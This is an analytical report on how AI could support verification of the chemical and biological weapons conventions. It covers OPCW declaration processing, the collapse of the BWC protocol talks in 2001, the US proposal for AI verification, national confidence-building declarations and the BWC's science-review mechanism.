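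This is the most direct technical fix for the weakness of the lists. The group wants designated laboratories to help validate such models, and warns that an adversary might design a molecule to fool them. Even an accurate model would not widen inspectors' mandate. In a routine visit they could use it to recognise a disguised or unfamiliar member of a listed family, but the treaty would still not direct them to look for unlisted poisons.

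### Sixteen recommendations

The most developed of the group's 16 recommendations concerns declarations. About 90 states submit them, in six languages, and they range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of those states use non-standard formats, including handwriting, which staff have to type in. The OPCW therefore cannot easily search the nearly three decades of information it holds on the chemical industry.

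The group proposes an AI system to digitise and translate each declaration, extract the data and store them in a searchable database. The system would not correct a state's errors, and a human expert would approve every record. It would run on computers cut off from outside networks, as similar tools do at the IAEA, and would begin with a small pilot. The OPCW could then find anomalies more easily, such as one country declaring exports of a scheduled chemical that its trading partner does not declare as imports. Such mismatches can have innocent causes, like a shipment that leaves in one year and arrives in the next, so a person would have to decide which ones to raise with the states involved.

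Better processing would help considerably, but mostly in the part of the system that already works. It can expose a careless or clumsy declaration but not a laboratory that nobody declared, and it would have found nothing on epibatidine.

Other recommendations go beyond the declared plants. The OPCW would keep a current list of companies and projects offering AI synthesis tools, focusing mainly on those anyone can use without checks, and would try to persuade them to adopt safeguards. It would also draw up indicators of misuse for national authorities, such as unusual queries on synthesis platforms, anonymous access for sensitive requests, and the rapid development of new precursors without a clear reason.

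The OPCW would see almost none of these signs itself. Companies hold the query logs, and software downloaded and run privately may leave no log with anyone else. Rapid work on new intermediates is also normal in drug research, so some of the indicators would produce many false alarms. The group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. A vendor list could still help reach companies that have never heard of the CWC, but it would depend on their cooperation.

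The group also suggests that the OPCW use AI to map chemicals similar to known agents and to search for synthesis routes that avoid scheduled precursors. This would show which gaps in the schedules matter most, and could help prepare detectors and treatments before an attack. The results would themselves be dangerous. Sophisticated hackers already target the OPCW, which blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails in the five months to March 2026. Keeping this work on a disconnected network is a sensible minimum, and the OPCW would have to decide how much to share with its member states.

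The remaining proposals include hiring data scientists, building a secure chatbot, training inspectors in virtual reality and pairing states that have advanced AI with states that do not. The group also recommends continued monitoring, arguing that no single time-limited study can keep up. Its own history supports this, since about 20 months passed between the Director-General's announcement of the group and its report, and its mandate ended before any 2026 models were released.

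### Reception and money

When the Executive Council met in March 2026, the report still needed formal adoption by the Board, which was next scheduled to meet in May, and then the Director-General's endorsement. In *Statement of the European Union*, Attas (2026) welcomed the work on AI's risks and opportunities. India (2026) was more guarded, asking for consultations among member states and for any use of AI to preserve human oversight, data security and existing verification standards. It also wanted governments to examine the cost and the effect on the Secretariat's structure and priorities. In their April briefing slides, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif described the group's analysis as purely scientific and left the political questions to the Director-General and the states.

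The OPCW had begun some related work before the report appeared. In 2025 it introduced an AI-supported platform that scans publications, patents and news for useful technology. Its AI Research Challenge selected four projects on identifying chemicals and tracing their origin. Thirty-nine participants from 28 states parties attended a workshop in Shanghai in June 2025, and the Secretariat plans to offer AI training every year. These activities fit the recommendations on monitoring and training, but none of them sets up the declaration system that was the group's main proposal on verification.

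Money is the obvious obstacle. In 2025, late payments by member states forced the OPCW to take €3.0 million from its reserve, the Working Capital Fund, and it narrowly avoided a second withdrawal. The Director-General told the Council that the 210 industry inspections planned for 2026 might not be feasible because of insecurity, restrictions in some countries and rising travel costs. The plan for 2027 is 241 inspections, the usual yearly total before the COVID-19 pandemic. Outside support is also less certain. The United States and the European Union paid for the AI group's activities, and Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that Washington has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

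Under these conditions, the declaration pilot has the strongest case for new funding. It would save staff time whether or not AI makes chemical weapons easier to develop, and the OPCW could stop it cheaply if it failed. The pilot would need a few data specialists from the start, because a system that nobody on the staff understands could introduce errors into legally sensitive records. The group warns that comparable systems elsewhere required substantial initial investment. Virtual reality training and a general chatbot could wait. The vendor list and misuse indicators should cost much less, and they at least address activity outside declared plants. Cutting inspections to fund any of this would be a poor trade, since software can help staff decide where to inspect but cannot take a sample.

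## Why the biological weapons ban has no verification, and whether AI could supply it

The OPCW struggles to pay for its inspections, but the BWC has no inspectors. Its parties have argued about verification (agreed procedures for judging whether states keep the treaty) for more than three decades, and their one serious attempt to negotiate a system failed in 2001. In September 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to verify the treaty. How far that could work depends on why the parties never agreed to human inspections, and the reasons are political as well as technical.

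### Why biology is hard to inspect

Inspectors cannot easily account for microbes the way they account for plutonium, because living organisms reproduce and die (Guthrie, 2025). A bacterium that divides every half hour multiplies about a millionfold in ten hours, given enough nutrients and room. A government could therefore destroy all but one vial of its stock before a visit and regrow the rest afterwards. Finding the vial would prove little, since hospitals and vaccine makers also keep dangerous microbes.

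Vaccine plants and weapons plants can use the same fermenters and freeze-dryers, so the equipment reveals little about a plant's purpose. Around 2000, the US Defense Department's Project Bacchus tested how conspicuous a small weapons plant would be. Contractors bought commercial equipment, assembled a working plant in the Nevada desert and grew harmless bacteria in it, reportedly for about $1.6 million.

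Companies also have a good reason to keep inspectors out. A biotechnology firm's most valuable property may be the strain in its fermenter and the conditions that make it grow well, and a sample would give inspectors the strain. OPCW teams can set their instruments to report only listed chemicals. A biological equivalent that tested only for the genes of listed pathogens would protect most trade secrets but would miss an unlisted or newly designed agent. Governments similarly worry that inspectors in their biodefence laboratories could learn which attacks the country cannot stop.

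Whether the ban can be verified depends on the standard. Some experts conclude that true verification is impossible, according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). No inspectorate can prove that a country has no hidden laboratory, and the OPCW can't do so for chemical weapons either. A more modest system could still make cheating slower, more expensive and harder to keep secret. Guthrie notes that doubling spending on verification does not double confidence, so governments have to decide how much is enough.

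### What the Soviet Union hid

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the BWC and was one of its three depositary governments, but it then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the mid-1970s, an apparently civilian organisation, Biopreparat, ran institutes and factories alongside the army's. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and made weapons from anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

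In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States challenged this explanation the following year, but under the BWC it could only request consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet officials repeated their explanation for over a decade, and some Western scientists found it plausible.

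The programme became known mainly through people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. American and Russian researchers then mapped where the Sverdlovsk victims had been on a single day in 1979, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

Visits had mixed results. British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied everything and kept them out of some areas, but the visitors saw test chambers and production capacity that made little sense for vaccines, and left convinced the programme was offensive. A 1992 agreement promised wider access, but Russia never opened its military biological sites. Routine inspection might not have stopped the programme, but it would have forced Moscow to file false declarations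 for dozens of sites and keep up the deception at each one, whereas under the BWC a flat denial was enough.

### From VEREX to the collapse of 2001

At their 1991 review conference, the parties set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study the technical side of verification. The experts identified 21 possible measures. Some required people or instruments on site, as with interviews, sampling, medical examinations and continuous monitoring. Others were remote, such as declarations, satellite images, data on transfers and surveillance of scientific publications. VEREX thought no single measure would be enough, but its September 1993 report found that some could strengthen the convention, particularly in combination. Guthrie says nobody has examined the technical side as thoroughly since. Several of the remote measures reappear in proposals for AI verification.

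A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol, and the group began work in January 1995. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1997) shows how little the delegates had settled two years later. Square brackets mark disputed text, including even the word "verification" in references to the future protocol. Under the draft, states would have declared their biodefence programmes and vaccine plants. Delegates were still arguing over high-containment laboratories, large fermenters, chambers for testing aerosols, and how far back to declare past weapons work, with 1946 as one option.

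By spring 2001 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had replaced the disputed passages with his own compromises in a composite text of about 200 pages. Under this text, each state would declare its most relevant facilities every year. A new international organisation would choose declared sites at random for short visits, largely to encourage accurate declarations. A state that suspected a violation could request an investigation of a facility or of an area with a suspicious outbreak. A facility investigation would need majority approval from the organisation's executive council, which made the right weaker than under the CWC, where a challenge inspection needs no such approval.

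Dozens of delegations had just spoken in favour of finishing the negotiation when the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group on 25 July 2001 that the United States would not support the draft protocol and that redrafting could not save it. He argued that it would not help anyone catch violators and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. The United States also feared that the protocol's promises on trade would weaken export controls.

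The strongest objection was that the protocol would not catch violators. Two-day visits to declared sites were never likely to uncover a secret laboratory, and supporters did not really claim they would. Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment, and his colleagues replied that Washington had compared the protocol with a perfect system when the real alternative was no system. The argument about secrets was weaker, because American chemical companies already accepted inspections under the CWC and the draft let the host restrict what visitors saw. Supporters also read the draft as leaving each export decision to the supplier's government.

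Weeks later the *New York Times* revealed Project Bacchus and other secret American biodefence work, including a plan to produce a modified anthrax strain. Washington described all of it as defensive, but visitors might well have asked awkward questions about it, which may help to explain Washington's reluctance.

The United States deserves the most blame, because it ended the talks and its negotiators had spent years limiting the visits that it then called ineffective. American drug companies had also pushed for limits. Their trade association could accept investigations of specific suspicions but opposed routine visits.

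Other governments had also damaged the negotiations. Russia wanted lists of agents and quantity thresholds, which could have let a cheating state claim that its stocks were within the permitted amount. Iran, China and several others wanted the protocol to restrain Western export controls. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who now chairs the Working Group, was posted to Geneva during the last stage of the talks, and Guthrie quotes his reminder that states still disagreed widely on many fundamental issues. The text might have failed even without the American refusal, but because of that refusal no other government had to decide whether to accept it.

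### The Trump proposal

On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He linked the idea to "reckless experiments overseas", which he blamed for the COVID-19 pandemic. The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the blog The Trench by an observer with 29 years at BWC meetings, found no official document explaining what the system would be.

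Russia quickly called the proposal "brilliant", according to Fluegel. It gave up nothing by praising it, since there was no design to object to. In December Russia blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting, which ended after one day.

American officials presented their ideas at a lunchtime event that day, 15 December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments complete their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, screen DNA orders and trace the source of an attack. He also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures". When he returned to verification in his final paragraph, he called for new thinking but did not mention AI. According to The Trench, the speakers sidestepped a non-governmental delegate's questions about how they would prepare AI for verification and show that it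 worked.

The United States did not submit a paper on the system to the Working Group that December. When the August 2026 session opened, its only working paper was from Iran, on another subject. CBW Events reports American interventions on verification in 2026, but they concern the limits of any future arrangement, not the design of an AI system. In February the United States proposed restricting the discussion to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy existing stocks. In August it questioned the phrase "legally-binding".

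Fluegel is more hopeful than The Trench, and treats the speech as a rare political opening with a US government that had resisted verification for decades. He suggests that Washington might invest in the BWC if doing so also helped export American AI. That seems plausible for software that helps poorer countries complete their declarations. American AI is less promising for judging compliance, because governments that fear American espionage would have little reason to trust it.

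Guthrie asks whether an internationally shared system would be trained on classified information, which might then leak, and whether states would trust conclusions that nobody could trace. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) describes AI verification of the BWC as still largely conceptual. The treaty also has no body that could assess an AI finding or hear a government's challenge to it.

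### What AI could compare

The most practical proposals would use AI to analyse information that governments and companies already produce. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests combining the parties' annual declarations with laws, budgets, purchases, patents, publications and health reports in many languages. Satellite images could help plan site visits. The AI might flag a laboratory that suddenly buys equipment for handling highly infectious microbes, or one whose scientists stop publishing.

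Both kinds of clue have precedents. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in journals, and correctly inferred that the work had become secret. In the 1990s UN inspectors in Iraq learned from suppliers that the country had imported nearly 40 tonnes of nutrient medium for growing microbes, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq could not account for the surplus, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents.

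People made both discoveries without AI. Software could run similar comparisons across many countries at once, but scientists also stop publishing when a grant ends or they join a company, and a health ministry may buy equipment in a hurry because of an outbreak. In Iraq the mismatch mattered because the Security Council had given the inspectors power to enter sites, question staff and demand records. They had already visited the main production plant, which Iraq presented as an animal-feed factory, but had been unable to prove its purpose.

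The available data would also skew the results, because countries that publish more give the software more to flag. Open states could therefore attract more suspicion than secretive ones. Most of the annual declarations submitted in 2025 were closed to the public but open to other BWC parties, so a system run for the parties would have more complete data than one built by outsiders. A government that knew what the software flagged could spread its purchases among several front companies or keep publishing harmless papers to avoid detection.

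Deciding what to look for is a separate problem. Researchers at King's College London and VERTIC, a London non-profit that specialises in verification, studied it using acquisition path analysis, a method the IAEA uses to map how a state could obtain material for a nuclear weapon (summarised in UNIDIR, 2026). They traced hypothetical biological programmes from obtaining an agent to turning it into a weapon, listed what an outsider might observe along the way, and asked which monitoring measures would detect those signs. They found important gaps when they tested the BWC's existing declarations this way.

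Negotiators can use this approach to compare measures by what they would detect, how intrusive they would be and what they would cost. Designers of an AI system could also use it to decide which data are worth collecting. But it is harder to apply to biology than to nuclear weapons, for which it was developed, because biology has no bottleneck equivalent to highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

Researchers on VERIBIO, a project at the University of Hamburg and the Technical University of Hamburg, are training an AI model to recognise the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process inside a plant. A departure from the fingerprint could mean that someone has substituted a strain that makes a harmful agent. The researchers aim to alert inspectors to the change without revealing confidential details of the process, which would address the industry's main objection in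 2001.

The work is at an early stage. A deployed version would need a trustworthy record of the legitimate process to compare against, and would have to tolerate ordinary variation between batches. The owner or the government would also have to allow monitoring, so a secret plant would have no such monitor.

Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a one-year voluntary pilot using declarations and public data, with a right of reply for any state the system flags. Its measures of success would include fuller declarations and the number of questions states resolve. These are useful, but they would not show whether the system can find a weapons programme. Organisers could test that by planting records of an invented programme in the data and checking whether the system finds them.

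### Why an alert needs an inspector

Even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms, because violators are rare. Suppose that AI monitors 10,000 facilities, five of which are doing prohibited work. It correctly flags 95% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of innocent facilities. These figures are illustrative, and probably generous to the software. On average, it would sort the facilities as follows:

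| | Facilities | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| Innocent | 9,995 | 199.9 | 9,795.1 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 205 | about 9,795 |

About five of the 205 alerts would be genuine. Even with no violators, the system would still raise 200 alerts. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.05%.

The system would still be valuable to an inspectorate. If inspectors picked 205 of the facilities at random, they would find an average of 0.1 violators, so the system would improve their odds more than fortyfold. But the OPCW carried out only about 205 industry inspections in 2025, on a budget many times larger than the BWC's.

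A second test with the same error rates would shorten the list to about four or five genuine alerts and four false ones, provided its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Real tests would rarely be independent. For example, a new vaccine plant with unusual purchases may also have unusual staffing and satellite images, all for the same innocent reason. Nobody can measure the 95% detection rate with confidence, because there are so few confirmed biological weapons programmes to test against. The calculation also leaves out any facility that the system does not know about.

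More data would help up to a point, but then someone has to go to the site, read the production records, talk to the staff and perhaps take samples. Under the present treaty, the accused state can refuse a visit, and an innocent state that refuses in order to protect a company's secrets looks the same as a guilty one. If governments have no right to inspect, AI could leave them with a long list of suspicions they have no agreed way to settle, and more material for false accusations.

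### The proposed group on verification

The parties may discuss inspection rights in a new body. At the February 2026 session of the Working Group, CBW Events found clear agreement that the 2027 review conference should create a group on compliance and verification, open to all parties. Under a 2025 draft, the group would examine concrete measures, "including possible legally-binding measures", to build confidence and to detect and deter violations. Delegates have discussed having it meet for 20 working days a year, which the treaty's support staff initially estimated would cost about $600,000. That is roughly 30% of the BWC's present budget, and any inspections would cost far more.

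The group would first have to decide what verification and compliance should cover. Guthrie (2024) reports that the diplomats coordinating the earlier talks were still asking that question. It would also have to decide what to do with the Ad Hoc Group's old negotiating drafts. When the subject returned in 2023, a few delegations wanted to resume from those drafts, while others preferred to search them for usable parts (Guthrie, 2023).

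The 2022 review conference chose the phrase "possible legally-binding measures" to avoid deciding in advance whether the measures would be binding. Some governments argue that no verification system works unless it binds everyone, and China has called for a legally binding protocol. Other delegations would accept binding core obligations supplemented by voluntary measures, which seems the better arrangement for AI. States could share data and test software voluntarily, but a duty to admit inspectors after a serious alert would achieve little if the suspected state could opt out.

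Delegations raised two objections to the American proposal to verify only Articles I and II. Some want verification to cover every article, including Article X on peaceful exchange, so that it would also check whether rich countries share technology. Others pointed out that further articles also contain prohibitions, such as Article III on transfers and assistance. Leaving out Article III would be especially odd for an AI system, since trade records are among the most useful data it could have. Those records could also show which exports governments had refused, which may be one reason exporting countries are wary of a wider scope.

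In August 2026 a Dutch-led group found compromise wording for most of the list of topics, drawing on the prohibitions in Article I. CBW Events reported that delegates had agreed almost all of it by the end of that session, although the agreement is provisional until they adopt the whole package. The Working Group's last scheduled chance to do so is its session from 7 to 11 December 2026. Even if it succeeds, Guthrie expects the new group to report to the review conference after next, in 2032, with substantive negotiations perhaps following. On that timetable, no inspector would visit a site under the BWC before the mid-2030s.

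## National declarations and the small secretariat of the biological treaty

The BWC has no inspections, so its parties' only formal tool for showing one another what they do in biology is a set of annual forms called confidence-building measures (CBMs). Governments fill in the forms, and a small office in Geneva collects and circulates them. Nobody checks the answers, and none of the forms mentions AI.

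### What the forms cover

The parties agreed the first four confidence-building measures at their 1986 review conference, while the dispute over the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak was still unresolved. Their stated aim was to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Experts from 39 countries met the following spring to settle the details, and the first returns were due in October 1987. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), the 1991 review conference added forms on laws, past weapons work and vaccine plants, and extended the laboratory form to biodefence programmes. The parties have made only minor changes since, most recently in 2011, when they revised several forms and dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists.

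| Form | What a government reports | AI-related activity it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest levels of containment | Automated or remotely operated laboratories with ordinary containment |
| A, part 2 | Biodefence programmes, including their sites and contractors | Models and contract research outside biodefence |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | Anything that happens before people, animals or plants fall ill |
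| C | Policy on publishing biological research | Release of model weights and datasets |
| E | Laws on biological weapons, trade and biosafety | Company practices that no law requires |
| F | Offensive and defensive programmes since 1946 | Current work |
| G | Plants that make human vaccines | Other automated production |

Returns are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year, so a government can wait fifteen months to report something that happened in January. If it has nothing to report, or nothing new, it can tick a box on the cover sheet.

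Form A requires states to report the floor area of high-containment laboratories, but no form covers computing power or the large collections of genetic and experimental data that largely determine what a biological AI model can do. A defence ministry that trained such a model to design vaccines would probably have to outline the work, because Form A covers biodefence research and its contractors. A university or drug company could train an identical model without appearing in any national declaration.

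Remote laboratories go undeclared for a different reason. A laboratory that assembles DNA or tests harmless proteins for paying customers does not need high containment, so it falls outside part 1 of Form A. Even a laboratory listed there need not reveal who directs its experiments. A government could therefore accurately declare every high-containment laboratory on its territory while a customer abroad ran worrying experiments at a site the government had no reason to list.

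### Who reads the returns

The Implementation Support Unit posts each return on a website where every BWC party can read it, but the public can read a return only if the government that wrote it agrees. According to a United Nations (2025) transcript of the Working Group's August 2025 session, 35% of that year's returns were public at that point and the rest were restricted, which implies that outsiders could read about 36 of them. The public share was between 35% and 40% from 2017 to 2021, so openness has not increased as participation has grown.

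Until 2006, UN staff combined the returns into a single document, often more than 1,000 pages long and in six languages, and sent printed copies to diplomats without translating anything. The website is far more convenient, and since 2024 it has offered machine translation. But the unit has no mandate to analyse the returns. Its chief, Daniel Feakes, told the August 2025 session that the parties did not design CBMs to assess compliance.

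Governments do not use the returns much either. At a Geneva workshop in late 2024, the unit polled the officials who act as national contact points for the treaty, and about 60 answered. Only 7% read other countries' returns regularly, 34% sometimes, 30% hardly ever and 29% never. The sample was small and not strictly representative, but these officials are more likely than most to be interested. In the same poll, 77% saw value in discussing the returns collectively, which the parties do not currently do.

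Regular participation is also poor evidence of honesty. Russia told the August 2025 session that it had taken part every year since 1987, when Biopreparat was still operating in secret. A false declaration does at least put a specific claim on record, which a defector or a later government may contradict, but people will notice the contradiction only if they have read the declaration.

### More returns from much the same core

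Participation has grown steadily. The unit received between 78 and 92 returns a year from 2017 to 2021, and participation reached half the parties only in 2021. CBW Events (2025) puts the totals at 106 in 2023 and 113 in 2024. The 2025 total had reached 117 by 9 December, about 62% of the 189 parties. CBW Events' *Slow reading* (2025) notes that this was the sixth record year in a row.

Most of the growth has come from states that had never reported or did so irregularly. The number that had never submitted a return fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, after nine countries submitted their first earlier that year. But only 63 states had reported every year since 2020, compared with 65 that reported every year from 2017 to 2021, though the August count may omit some regular reporters that were late. The 2025 figures imply that at least half of the 72 states that had not reported by December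 had done so in an earlier year.

The number of returns shows little about their content, because a return full of "nothing new to declare" counts the same as a detailed account of a biodefence programme. The unit has also found that governments interpret the boxes on the cover sheet differently. In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list doubts about completeness and accuracy among the system's main limits, along with low participation, little analysis and restricted access.

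Many omissions are probably innocent. In a 2024 poll of contact points, 42% had worked on CBMs for only one or two years, and nearly half said they needed guidance or substantial help. Some had no legal authority to demand information from other ministries. These officials would find it even harder to get information from an AI company about its training data.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), circulated that October, would encourage struggling governments to send partial returns as an interim step. Smaller states favour this, and CBW Events (2025) reports that delegates wanted full returns to remain the aim. Partial returns are a sensible way to get a government started, since the first return seems to be the hardest. They would also make the annual total of returns an even weaker guide to how much the parties have disclosed.

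### Proposals to change the forms

Governments have proposed many revisions to the declaration forms since 2017, including stating clearly that Form A covers civilian as well as military biodefence, adding short descriptions of laws to Form E, and reporting exports of genetic material linked to controlled microbes. Another proposal would extend Form G to vaccine plants licensed only by a foreign regulator. None of the main proposals that the BWC Implementation Support Unit summarised in 2022 dealt with AI.

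Russia wants to extend Form G to animal vaccines, which is fairly uncontroversial on technical grounds because the equipment is similar. It also wants a new form on military biomedical work that a state carries out in other countries. Russia has long accused the United States of running military biological programmes in former Soviet republics. The United States says it was helping those countries detect disease and secure their laboratories.

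The second proposal has some merit, because armed forces do run medical laboratories abroad and the current forms may reveal little about them. But "military medical biological activities" could cover ordinary disease surveillance, and states would have good reason to expect Russia to use their answers in further accusations. The form would also not cover a military customer who used a commercial laboratory abroad over the internet, unless the parties defined "activities" to include remote work.

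The October 2025 draft report would have started a review of all the forms at the 2027 review conference and repeated it every five years. Iran had already objected in August 2025 that no new procedure was necessary. By the Working Group's meeting on 17 August 2026, the text only encouraged parties to consider revising and adding to the forms. The United Nations transcript of that meeting records that Russia wanted the parties to "develop" new forms, while Australia, the United States, France and Japan preferred "consider developing". Australia, the United States and the United Arab Emirates also objected to wording under which the 2032 review conference would approve the results.

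A sentence on voluntary transparency measures, such as inviting foreign experts to visit a biodefence laboratory, was just as contentious. Russia wanted to delete it unless the report also named specific proposals for new forms, including Russia's own. France and Germany wanted to keep it, and France pointed out that the section contained no other transparency measures.

Peru negotiated a compromise on 21 August that balanced changes to the forms against voluntary measures. At lunchtime, Iran and the United States asked for more time, and Australia sent word of its agreement that afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript. The parties have provisionally agreed how to discuss changes to the forms but have not changed any.

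If they do get that far, a short question about AI in part 2 of Form A would be a good start. Governments could say whether their biodefence programmes train biological AI models or use automated laboratories, and whether contractors do the work. Officials can find this out about their own programmes, and a general description need not expose military weaknesses. A yearly census of every model would be much less useful, because more than a thousand such tools already exist and small countries struggle with the present forms. National laws are a better way to reach the companies that make them.

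### Five officers in Geneva

The 2006 review conference created the Implementation Support Unit within UNODA. Before then, UN staff had no explicit authority even to remind a government that its declaration was late. The unit now sends reminders, runs the website, compiles statistics on participation and connects states that need help with states that offer it. It also organises the treaty's meetings and keeps a database of requests and offers under Article X.

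The unit is tiny. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists its chief, four other officers and an intern. The OPCW has about 500 staff and a yearly budget of around €80 million, while the whole BWC, including its meetings, has roughly $2 million a year. Much of the difference comes from the OPCW's inspections, which the unit does not have to carry out, but the unit still has almost no spare capacity for a new task.

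When the CBMs began in 1986, the UN refused to fund them from its regular budget, and the parties did not explicitly agree to pay either. The parties now pay, but some pay late. In 2018 the resulting shortage threatened the annual meeting, and the parties set up a small reserve that relies on voluntary contributions. The budget and the unit's yearly report were on the agenda of the December 2025 meeting that ended after one day.

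Voluntary contributions have also paid for most of the recent progress. Between 2022 and August 2025, the unit held 55 training sessions on CBMs for 1,888 people from 145 parties. Feakes credited the rise in returns largely to such outreach and warned that the rise could reverse if donors stopped paying. He suggested that the parties fund some of this core work from their regular contributions.

The October 2025 draft would add to the unit's tasks: setting up a comprehensive training programme, holding regular courses, running a network of national experts who help with returns, improving the website and maintaining a second one for lessons from voluntary visits. The unit would also gather scientists' views on new technology, though only "within existing mandates and available resources". Regular contributions would pay for part of the courses, but when delegates went through a later draft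 that December, CBW Events recorded the complaint that it added tasks without funds. Iran has argued for online training and voluntary funding, which would be cheaper but would leave the work as insecure as it is now.

### What the office could do with AI

The most realistic use of AI is to help national officials draft their returns. A drafting aid could carry over last year's answers, explain questions in the official's own language and point out blanks before the government submits anything. The unit already helps states with their returns, and offering this aid wouldn't require it to judge anyone. The main danger is that the software could fill gaps with plausible text, making a return look complete when it contains nothing that a laboratory or ministry has confirmed. The aid should therefore leave unanswered questions blank.

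AI could also make the archive searchable. The archive holds more than 2,300 returns going back to 1987, and governments still send most new ones as email attachments. Only 30 of the 102 returns received by mid-August 2025 came through the online platform. A language model could extract the laboratories, laws and vaccine plants from each return into a common table. A government could then see, for example, that a biodefence site listed in a neighbour's return one year was missing the next, and ask why.

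The parties' 2006 rules forbid circulating a state's return further without its express permission. So the unit could not simply upload restricted returns to a commercial chatbot, and would need a system that runs on computers under UN control. Someone would also have to check the output, since a mistranslated sentence about a biodefence experiment could start a diplomatic dispute. The OPCW's proposed system for chemical declarations would need similar safeguards, but the OPCW has far more people to operate them.

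The unit's mandate determines what it could do beyond search. The October 2025 draft would let it compile "factual information" that helps states identify trends. This could include counting how many governments report laws on DNA synthesis. Switzerland wants the unit's reports to cover the substance of returns in more detail, while Iran wants to keep open-source information out of them. Flagging a particular country's return as suspicious would make this clerical office a verification body without inspectors, and neither position would authorise that.

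The unit has five officers and uncertain funding, so it should build the drafting aid first. The aid would cost less than processing four decades of documents, and a government could correct the software's mistakes before any other state saw them.

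## How the biological treaty reviews new science

Article XII of the BWC requires the parties to take new science into account when they review the treaty, but they have no permanent body of scientists to help them. They have relied on ad hoc expert panels and occasional papers from national delegations, according to the International Science Council (2025). These reviews have kept governments in agreement that the ban covers new technology, but there is little sign that the reviews have changed what any government does.

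### From gene splicing to AI

Genetic engineering began in 1973, two years before the BWC took effect. For the first review conference, in 1980, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wrote a joint paper on new science. They accepted that gene splicing could produce agents with new properties, but thought these were unlikely to improve on natural agents enough to give governments a strong new reason to make them. The conference then declared that Article I was comprehensive enough to cover recent developments.

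The Soviet Union was already trying to engineer antibiotic-resistant bacteria for its secret weapons programme. The Soviet officials who worked on the paper may not have known this, but their government had the motive that the paper played down. In 1986 the parties recorded their apprehension about genetic engineering and reaffirmed that Article I applied to it, but the Soviet work continued.

The parties were slower to deal with synthetic genomics. In 2002 researchers in New York announced that they had built infectious poliovirus from DNA ordered from a company. The review conference that began in 2001 had broken off without a final declaration, so the parties made no joint statement on new science until 2006. The topics they then chose for the next few years, listed in a meeting paper from the United Nations (2007), included research oversight and codes of conduct but no regular review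 of science. The 2011 conference, which met during a dispute over experiments to make bird flu spread between ferrets, made science a standing item for the annual meetings of 2012 to 2015, starting with DNA sequencing, DNA synthesis and computational tools. By then, several DNA companies had formed a consortium to screen orders, and the US government had published its own screening guidance.

The best-known paper on CRISPR gene editing appeared in June 2012, six months after the parties had set their discussion topics through 2015. The 2016 review conference could not agree on a programme for the following years and left it to the 2017 annual meeting. Gene editing did not get its own agenda item until August 2018, at a two-day meeting of experts. That December, the parties recorded that they had reached no consensus on any outcome from the year's expert meetings.

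At the 2022 review conference, which opened two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the parties decided to develop a science and technology mechanism, a standing body to review new science and advise them. AI has since come up in the BWC Working Group. The group's chair, Ambassador Meyer, pointed to recent reports of AI-designed viruses when opening the August 2026 session, according to CBW Events. But the science recommendations in the group's October 2025 draft do not mention AI by name. They encourage governments to watch "emerging and converging technologies" and to do voluntary horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of new risks.

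No government is publicly known to have ended a weapons programme, or rewritten its research rules, mainly because of one of these reviews. The clearest practical effects were indirect. For example, after the parties discussed codes of conduct in 2005, the Dutch government asked its national academy to write one. The reviews may also have had effects that never became public, since a government that quietly dropped a weapons project would have no reason to announce it. But the main changes in how companies handle DNA orders came from industry and national policy.

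### Three bodies in one mechanism

Governments considered three models for the new mechanism. A limited body would resemble the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, with a couple of dozen experts. It could work through technical detail, but its members would come from only some of the parties. An open body would let every party have an expert, which matters most to countries with few scientists. However, a meeting of nearly 190 people could easily turn into another diplomatic conference. A hybrid would combine the two. By late 2023, a considerable majority of the delegations that stated a preference wanted a hybrid, according to BWPP, a civil-society network that monitors the treaty. The chair's 2024 proposal, described by CBW Events, followed that model.

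The table combines the October 2025 draft with changes that delegates provisionally agreed in 2026.

| | Review Group | Reporting Committee | Temporary working groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | One expert from each party that wants to take part | Up to 25 experts | Up to 15, including outside experts |
| Who appoints them | Each government | The review conference, from governments' nominees | The group's chair proposes names and the parties approve them |
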